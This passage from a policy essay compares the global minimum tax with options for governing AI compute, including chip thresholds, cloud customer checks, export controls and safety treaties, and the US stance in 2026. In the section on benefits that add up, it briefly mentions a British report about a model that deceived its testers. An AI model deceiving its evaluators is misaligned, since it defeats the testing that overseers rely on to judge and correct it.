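An American tax on AI revenue could still help other countries. If Congress taxed OpenAI's revenue at 3 percent, American officials would find it harder to argue that a 3 percent tax in France was illegitimate in principle. The two governments would also have a practical reason to negotiate, because a company that owed both taxes on the same French sales would want one government to give it credit for the tax it paid to the other. None of these bills is likely to become law under Trump, but they may influence what a Democratic candidate promises in 2028.

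Clausing's plan depends on that election. To carry it out, a president who took office in January 2029 would have to get a large corporate tax increase through Congress in time for the review of the minimum tax, which is due to finish that year.

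## What this means for rules on computing power

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in large data centres. A government that controls the chips or the data centres can find out who is training these models, influence who gets the hardware, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Researchers call this compute governance. It faces the same difficulty as the minimum tax, because most leading developers are American and a country that wants their business can offer looser rules than its neighbours.

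*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. Sellers can withhold chips, which can't be copied the way algorithms can. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies make them. Regulating chips has limits because some dangerous models need little computing power and better algorithms keep reducing how much a given model needs.

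Most proposed rules apply only above a threshold of computing power. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same day he renounced the tax deal.

### Three places where a rule could apply

Suppose a group of countries agrees that outside experts must test any model trained above that threshold, and the United States objects. An American developer trains most of its models in Texas and a few in Norway, and sells them in France. The countries could apply their rule in three places, which match the three tax rules:

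| Where the rule applies | Matching tax rule | Who could apply it to this developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre stands | Domestic top-up tax | Norway | Training in Texas |
| Where the developer has its headquarters | Parent-country rule | Only the United States | Everything, if Washington refuses |
| Where the developer sells the model | Backstop rule | France | Models the developer never sells in France |

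Norway has the clearest right to act, since the data centre is on its territory. But it has less reason to act than a low-tax country has to charge a top-up tax. The tax brings in money, while a testing rule costs money and may drive the developer away. The developer wouldn't have to move its chips or engineers, because the engineers could run the next job in Texas.

A French rule would help Norway, because the developer would gain little by leaving Norway if it had to pass the test to sell in France anyway. The backstop rule protected low-tax countries in the same way. If France exempted American developers, Norway would lose that protection.

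A headquarters rule would cover the most, including training abroad and models that the developer keeps for its own use. Without American support, though, it would apply only to developers based in other countries. France could test Mistral's models, but Mistral could then complain that this put it at a disadvantage to its American competitors, as Merz complained that the minimum tax did to German companies.

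France's rule resembles the backstop because it responds to something that happened in Texas. I think France's rule is easier to defend, because it concerns a product that French customers use rather than a foreign parent company's tax bill. Governments already block foreign cars and medicines that fail safety tests. The rule would resemble the backstop much more closely if France fined the developer's Paris office over a model the developer had never sold in France.

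The developer could withhold its best models from France, which would hurt French businesses that rely on them. The US government could respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital taxes. A market rule would also probably leave out military AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and similar exceptions recur across the countries covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

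### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require these companies to check their largest customers, as banks do.

The provider already tracks how many chips each customer rents and for how long so that it can bill for them, and from this it can estimate how many operations the customer has used. A customer that rented 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ran them at a third of their top speed would take nearly a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before the customer crosses it, the provider would verify the company, its owners and the general purpose of the work. It would report high-risk customers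 to the government and cut off any that had not passed the checks.

Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several providers. Bank customers did the same with cash when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

Other countries could run such a scheme for data centres on their own territory, including American-owned ones. But Egan and Heim expected an American scheme to matter worldwide because American companies dominate the cloud market. For the same reason, a scheme without the United States would miss most of that market. It would also struggle with companies such as Google, which train models in their own data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider has unusually strong incentives to help falsify reports when it is also the developer or the developer's close partner.

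Retaliation would probably be mild if a country checked only the customers of its own data centres, and harsher if it demanded Amazon's records on American customers in Virginia. Heim and Fist's paper discusses the reverse case, in which American providers report on customers in allied countries. It suggests sending the reports to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the United States. This arrangement would not help if the customer were American and the US government did not want the reports.

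### Denying chips to countries with lax oversight

Heim and colleagues expect some governments to keep oversight light to attract AI companies, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. To counter this, they propose a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

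Both proposals build on American export controls, so they could work against a country like Ireland but not against the United States. American companies design most of the chips, and the largest stock of them is already in American data centres. To put pressure on the United States, a club of other countries would have to withhold Taiwanese manufacturing or Dutch machinery. The US government would probably treat that as an attack on its national security and retaliate with much more than tariffs.

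Ireland's history suggests a gentler remedy. It began charging the domestic top-up tax once other countries were ready to collect the money instead, and no one had to cut it off from anything. For AI, countries could similarly test every model sold to their citizens, so that a developer would gain little by training it in a country with lax rules.

### Certification backed by import restrictions

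*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Aviation already works partly like this. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of international standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also compares import restrictions on AI with aviation.

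In a stricter version of the scheme, a country would have to write the import ban into its own law to be certified. Enforcement usually fails because each government would rather leave punishment to others. Here the ban would apply unless a government changed the rules. The tax package uses a milder form of this idea to discourage countries from waiving their domestic top-up taxes for American groups.

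The scheme could legally start without the United States, because each member would act through its own laws. In practice, it would be the most provocative of these proposals. If the United States were uncertified, members would have to ban American chatbots and, on a broad reading, any car or medicine designed with American AI. The bans would badly hurt members' own economies, and the United States would also retaliate.

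Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left the stricter version, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed. The tax case suggests that the agreement could also weaken if its members came under pressure, because changing a default together is much easier than escaping it alone. EU law obliged most member states to apply the backstop rule, but their governments still agreed together to exempt American companies.

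### Counting chips and tracing their use

Chips are easier to count than profits because they have to be physically shipped, while a company can move profits on paper. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concludes that tracking chips from the factory is likely to work better for international agreements than watching data centres alone. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international chip registry.

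But companies can move their use of chips across borders as easily as they move profit. An engineer in London can start a training run in Texas or Malaysia, and a company that cannot buy chips can rent them elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls alone cannot show how a buyer uses a chip or whether the chip has moved on to a third country.

Regulators also lose track of some chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the smuggled chips would be less than 1 percent of it. They would still be enough for a training run above Biden's threshold if one developer gathered them in one place,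 so a safety regulator that missed them could miss a dangerous model. A tax authority that missed 1 percent of profits would lose only about 1 percent of its revenue.

### Where the computing power is

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI. That left about a tenth for everyone else. These shares may have changed, because the world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. But the United States still has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI.

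Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that computing power is in their data centres outside the United States, where other governments can regulate it.

The analogy with the minimum tax is weakest for computing power. The domestic top-up tax works because American companies book so much of their profit abroad. If every country except the United States and China regulated its own data centres, the rules would cover only about a tenth of the computing power. The domestic top-up tax, the part of the minimum tax that survived best, would therefore be the least useful part to copy for AI. Countries would have to rely mostly on market rules, which resemble the backstop that other countries gave up for American companies.

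### American export controls in late 2026

The United States also decides which other countries can buy advanced chips. It began restricting sales to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, relaxed its policy on China. It used to refuse licences for certain chips by default and now considers applications case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.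 The US government therefore already requires customer checks, though to protect its technology rather than to make AI safer.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the existing limits by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

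- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
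- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The restrictions depend partly on where a company has its headquarters, as the parent-country rule and the American tax exemption do. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described guidance that takes the same approach to chip sales, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The United States objected to extraterritorial taxes, but it now regulates what a data centre in Brazil may do for a customer from Shenzhen. It can argue that the chips contain American technology, but the rule still makes it harder for Washington to object in principle to extraterritorial AI rules.

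The controls also make retaliation easier. In the tax dispute, Republicans needed Congress to pass Section 899. If Malaysia adopted a rule for data centres that American officials disliked, they could delay licences under the existing system. Malaysia would have few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Whether chip suppliers could act against Washington

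American companies cannot make their chips alone. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The chips' memory comes mostly from South Korea, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Belfield notes that only one to three companies operate at many steps of this supply chain, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on an international control list for nuclear technology.

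In principle, Taiwan could sell chips only to data centres that accept safety inspections. That condition would cover new chips in Texas, which Norway's rule could not. Taiwan could also impose it alone, whereas resisting Section 899 required a large group of countries to stay united.

But the United States could retaliate against any of these suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that controlling one bottleneck does not end dependence elsewhere. ASML relies on outside suppliers and makes light sources for its most advanced machines in California. The United States also claims control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on it for defence, and so does the Netherlands through NATO.

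These governments have mostly used their position to support Washington. The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. They have sometimes resisted requests to go further, and in October 2025 Taiwan publicly rejected an American proposal that half the chips the United States needs be made on American soil. These refusals were much smaller steps than cutting off American buyers would be.

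China is the clearest case of a supplier using its position against Washington. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Under a truce that November, China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China won this concession by threatening a supply that American industry needed. But China does not rely on American protection, so its success is weak evidence of what Taiwan or the Netherlands could risk.

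The suppliers' leverage may also shrink, because export restrictions encourage buyers to stockpile and governments to fund domestic factories. The United States is already subsidising new chip plants. If Taiwan or the Netherlands wanted to attach safety conditions to its exports, it would have more influence before those plants could replace foreign supply.

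## What this means for AI safety agreements

The minimum tax still raises money even though American groups are exempt from two of its three rules. A safety agreement with the same exemption might achieve very little, because the developers most likely to build a dangerous model would be outside it.

American groups are about a quarter of those covered by the minimum tax, but in 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, very crudely, that danger is proportional to computing power, and that an agreement removes nine tenths of the danger from every developer it covers. Then 10 percent of the danger remains if the agreement covers everyone, and 77.5 percent remains if it exempts developers in the United States. People in countries that complied with the agreement would still be at risk, because a model trained in Texas could help someone make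 a biological weapon that kills people abroad.

### Benefits that add up and benefits set by the least careful

The economist Scott Barrett classifies international public goods by how countries' efforts combine, and *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) applies his classification to AI. For some goods, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, efforts add up, so each country's cuts help a little whatever the others do. Others, such as eradicating a disease, depend on the weakest effort, because one country that lets the disease circulate can undo everyone else's work.

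> benefit that adds up = the sum of all countries' efforts
>
> benefit set by the least careful = the smallest effort any country makes

If nine countries each make an effort of 10 and the tenth country makes an effort of 1, a benefit that depends on the total effort is 91 out of a possible 100, while a benefit that depends on the lowest effort is 1 out of a possible 10.

When the benefits of each country's efforts add up, a country is tempted to let others do the work. But when the benefit depends on the least careful country, each country has good reason to match the others and no reason to do more than the least careful one, so one large holdout can lead the rest to lower their efforts to its level.

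| Safety measure | How its benefit works | What remains if the United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Mostly adds up | Reports from everyone except the leading developers |
| Shared testing methods | Mostly adds up | Better tests for any country that uses them |
| Protecting models from theft | Set by the least careful | Little, if thieves can take an equally capable model from an American company |
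| Limits on development | Mostly set by the least careful | Little, if the leading developers carry on |

Japan can use a British report about a model that deceived its testers whether or not the US also shares reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods as areas where even competitors would benefit from cooperating. But a test that a model must pass before a company can train or release it acts as a limit on development, and one country can undo much of the benefit by waiving the test.

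Barrett puts bans in a separate category, mutual restraint, which includes the non-use of nuclear weapons. How closely a limit on AI development fits the weakest-effort pattern depends on where the danger comes from. If many developers each had a small chance of causing a serious accident, every developer that stopped would lower the total risk, and a partial agreement would be well worth having. A partial agreement looks much worse if one very capable model is enough to cause a catastrophe. It could even do harm if careful developers stopped and a careless one took the lead.

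A great power might also provide some safety without any agreement, because a disaster would harm it too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) suggests that such a country could set standards mainly for its own benefit and still protect everyone else. But the paper warns that great powers acting separately could make a race worse.

### Whether the leading country would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, use a simple model to ask when a country would keep to an AI agreement or join one. They are interested in chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what the chips had been used for, so the model assumes that countries can eventually detect cheating. It has two rival powers and these payoffs:

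- Each gets 1 if both keep the agreement.
- If they race and avoid a catastrophe, the winner gets more than 1 (1.5 in the main example) and the loser gets 0.
- If the race ends in catastrophe, both get 0.

> expected value of racing = value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

A country should prefer the agreement when this is below 1. Aarne and Petrie's main example assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. With these numbers, a member should cheat only if cheating gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Fast detection helps because it keeps that chance close to 50 percent.

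Joining is the same decision, except that one country may start well ahead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that joining can still pay for a country with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values. That is right, but the values in their main example are not enough. The leader's expected value from racing is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so it would narrowly prefer to race. The result is sensitive to how much the leader values winning:

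| Value of winning | Racing, 10% chance of catastrophe | Racing, 30% chance of catastrophe | Joining pays if the chance of catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Above zero |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.84 | Above 17% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.12 | Above 38% |
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.68 | Above 58% |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions when the leader prefers to race. In the main example, the follower has a 20 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.27 to it and the agreement is worth 1. If the follower gave the leader something worth 0.1, the leader would get 1.1 by joining and the follower would keep 0.9. The follower could offer better access to its market, secure supplies of rare earths, or a larger share of whatever computing power the agreement allowed. But exempting the leader from the rules, as other governments exempted the US from the minimum tax, would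 give up most of the safety.

The model probably makes joining look too attractive, because it gives losing a race no more value than a catastrophe. A country that came second in AI could still be rich and secure. If losing were worth 0.5, the leader's expected value from racing in the main example would rise from 1.08 to 1.17. The model also includes no small countries, so we can't use it to judge whether a group like the EU could influence the two leaders.

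### What the leading country would be asked to sign

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, which would let development continue unless tests found an unacceptable risk. Government AI safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power and revise it over time. Earlier proposals set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, all below the 10²⁶ in Biden's reporting order.

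The institutes would test each model above the threshold during training, with access to its inner workings where necessary. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

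The main technical weakness of an AI safety agreement is the tests it relies on. The UK AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result. A government that wanted its leading developer to keep operating could therefore often find a technical reason to allow it.

Members would also need to know how the restrictions end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies this question for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and no member can switch off another's chips. Countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

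Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. That would give the other members time to respond if a non-member started building one.

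The withdrawal clause is meant for a threat from outside the agreement, but the leading country could use it for other reasons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice to leave the Paris Agreement, according to Finke's survey of past treaties. None of the treaties Finke surveyed set specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. With an expiry date, which the American tax exemption lacks, members would at least have to decide again whether to keep the agreement.

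### The American position in December 2026

The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, but it has started to discuss narrow safety measures with China.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the administration decided to press the other G20 countries not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the administration was not proposing alternative rules. This is a harder starting point than the tax dispute, in which Washington could ask other countries to recognise an American minimum tax.

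Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that there were no grounds for pausing development and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

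The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, both announced in August 2025. In *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics*, Danny Werfel (2025), who ran the US tax authority under Biden and worked with the OECD on the 2021 deal, warned that the United States would lose influence over AI rules by staying away, as it had over tax. The warning looked stronger in September 2025 than it does now, because four months later the United States won an exemption from tax rules it had refused to adopt. That may have taught the administration that it benefits from staying out.

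China, by contrast, is publicly open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July it launched its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Contacts between the United States and China have been more practical than the speeches. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary who also negotiated the tax exemption, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

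Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the alert system, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week after that, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

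Everything on this list is the kind of cooperation whose benefits add up. Neither side has offered to limit what its developers build. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The administration has intervened at home more than its speeches suggest. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

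Several AI bills have been introduced in Congress or proposed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

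Trump could veto any of these, even with Democrats in control of Congress from January. Without a law, an American promise on AI would depend on one president's signature, as the promise on the minimum tax did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that long-term cooperation becomes nearly impossible when one administration negotiates safety standards and the next abandons them.

### Whether American rules could count as equivalent

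Other countries could try the solution they used for the minimum tax. They would adopt common safety rules, treat the American system as equivalent, and exempt American developers for as long as that system met certain criteria. A developer in San Francisco would then answer to American regulators, and France would let it sell its models without a second set of tests.

Some recognition of this kind is probably unavoidable. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because the tests need security clearances and access to company secrets. Even under a full treaty, France would have to rely on American officials' results for American models, but both countries would have agreed on what the tests covered. If France instead accepted American law as equivalent, the United States would also decide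 what to test.

An equivalence test could draw on Belfield's plan for national regulation. Under this plan, developers would notify the government before a very large training run and show that they could protect the model from theft. Data centres would report how much computing power each customer used, and independent experts would test models before release. An International AI Agency would monitor how well countries applied these rules.

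American rules in late 2026 meet only part of such a test:

| Requirement | American rules |
|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Biden's federal requirement revoked in 2025 |
| Tests before release | Federal access up to 30 days before release, voluntary |
| Incident reports | Required by California within 15 days, and by New York within 72 hours from January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Required by Illinois every year from 2028 |
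| Power to stop a model | Used once in June 2026, through export controls |

The legal duties come mostly from three states. The federal government could not promise other countries that the states would keep those duties, and Congress could override them. A strict test would therefore require a federal law. That law would also have to cover models that companies use internally, since a developer could have a dangerous model for months before trying to sell it.

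The tax exemption shows several ways governments could weaken the test. The simplest is to base the criteria on what American law already requires, as the tax package does. An AI safety agreement might require "a framework for government access to advanced models". The June order would meet that requirement, even though it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

Averaging would be worse for safety than for tax. The United States won recognition even though its minimum tax uses global averaging. If four American developers tested every model and a fifth tested none, the average testing rate would be 80 percent, but the first four developers' tests would not make the fifth developer's models safer. An equivalence test for safety would have to apply to each developer separately, and probably to each model above the threshold.

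Timing is another problem. The tax package gives the United States three months to report that it has weakened its tax system, which is almost half of the seven-month lead that Finke assumes. A safety agreement would need to suspend recognition automatically when a country repealed a rule or failed to report a serious incident, and that country could not have a veto over restoring recognition.

Other governments would want the same treatment. If members accepted a voluntary American framework, China could fairly ask them to accept its own rules, and they would struggle to justify refusing. If both countries certified themselves, the agreement would cover almost none of the world's most advanced AI. Members could still usefully share incident reports and testing methods, but they should not describe this as a limit on dangerous development.

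### Whether fear of catastrophe changes the leader's incentives

A good argument against this pessimism is that an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too. By contrast, the United States lost nothing when American companies escaped the minimum tax, and Congress had little reason to care whether France collected its revenue. If American leaders came to believe that a catastrophe was likely, they would want limits on their own developers and would want China to accept the same limits.

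Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. Grace describes how a shared understanding of nuclear war helped create a taboo that has held since 1945, even when breaking it would have brought a military advantage. Finke writes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Countries that feared such a war later accepted international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as an attack on their sovereignty.

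Aarne and Petrie's model gives a similar result. If the value of winning is 1.5, the leader in the earlier example changes its mind when the chance of catastrophe rises above 17 percent. No comparable change was possible with the minimum tax, because no effect on other countries' revenue could have made the exemption bad for American companies.

However, the reply works only if the government fears what its own developers are building. In the model, the leader gets nothing if it loses, so the only risk that affects its decision is the chance of a catastrophe after it wins. American officials who trusted their own companies and feared only Chinese models would have no more reason to join, and might race harder. Trump has argued along these lines, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up.

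Some of those developers say that it should. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both addressed the Security Council in September. Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Altman called for fast, shared incident reports and said OpenAI would slow down again if necessary. American multinationals never asked for a higher minimum tax in this way. But the AI industry is divided, and both companies would gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

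China also gives Washington a reason to negotiate that it did not have in the tax dispute. An accident with a Chinese model could seriously harm the United States, while no country could have done so by applying the backstop rule. That may be why Bessent proposed an alert system to Beijing in the same week that Trump rejected global controls at the UN. If fear leads to limits on development, the first ones will probably come from a deal between these two governments. Other countries may then have to decide whether to accept terms they did not negotiate, as most of the Inclusive Framework did after the G7 statement.
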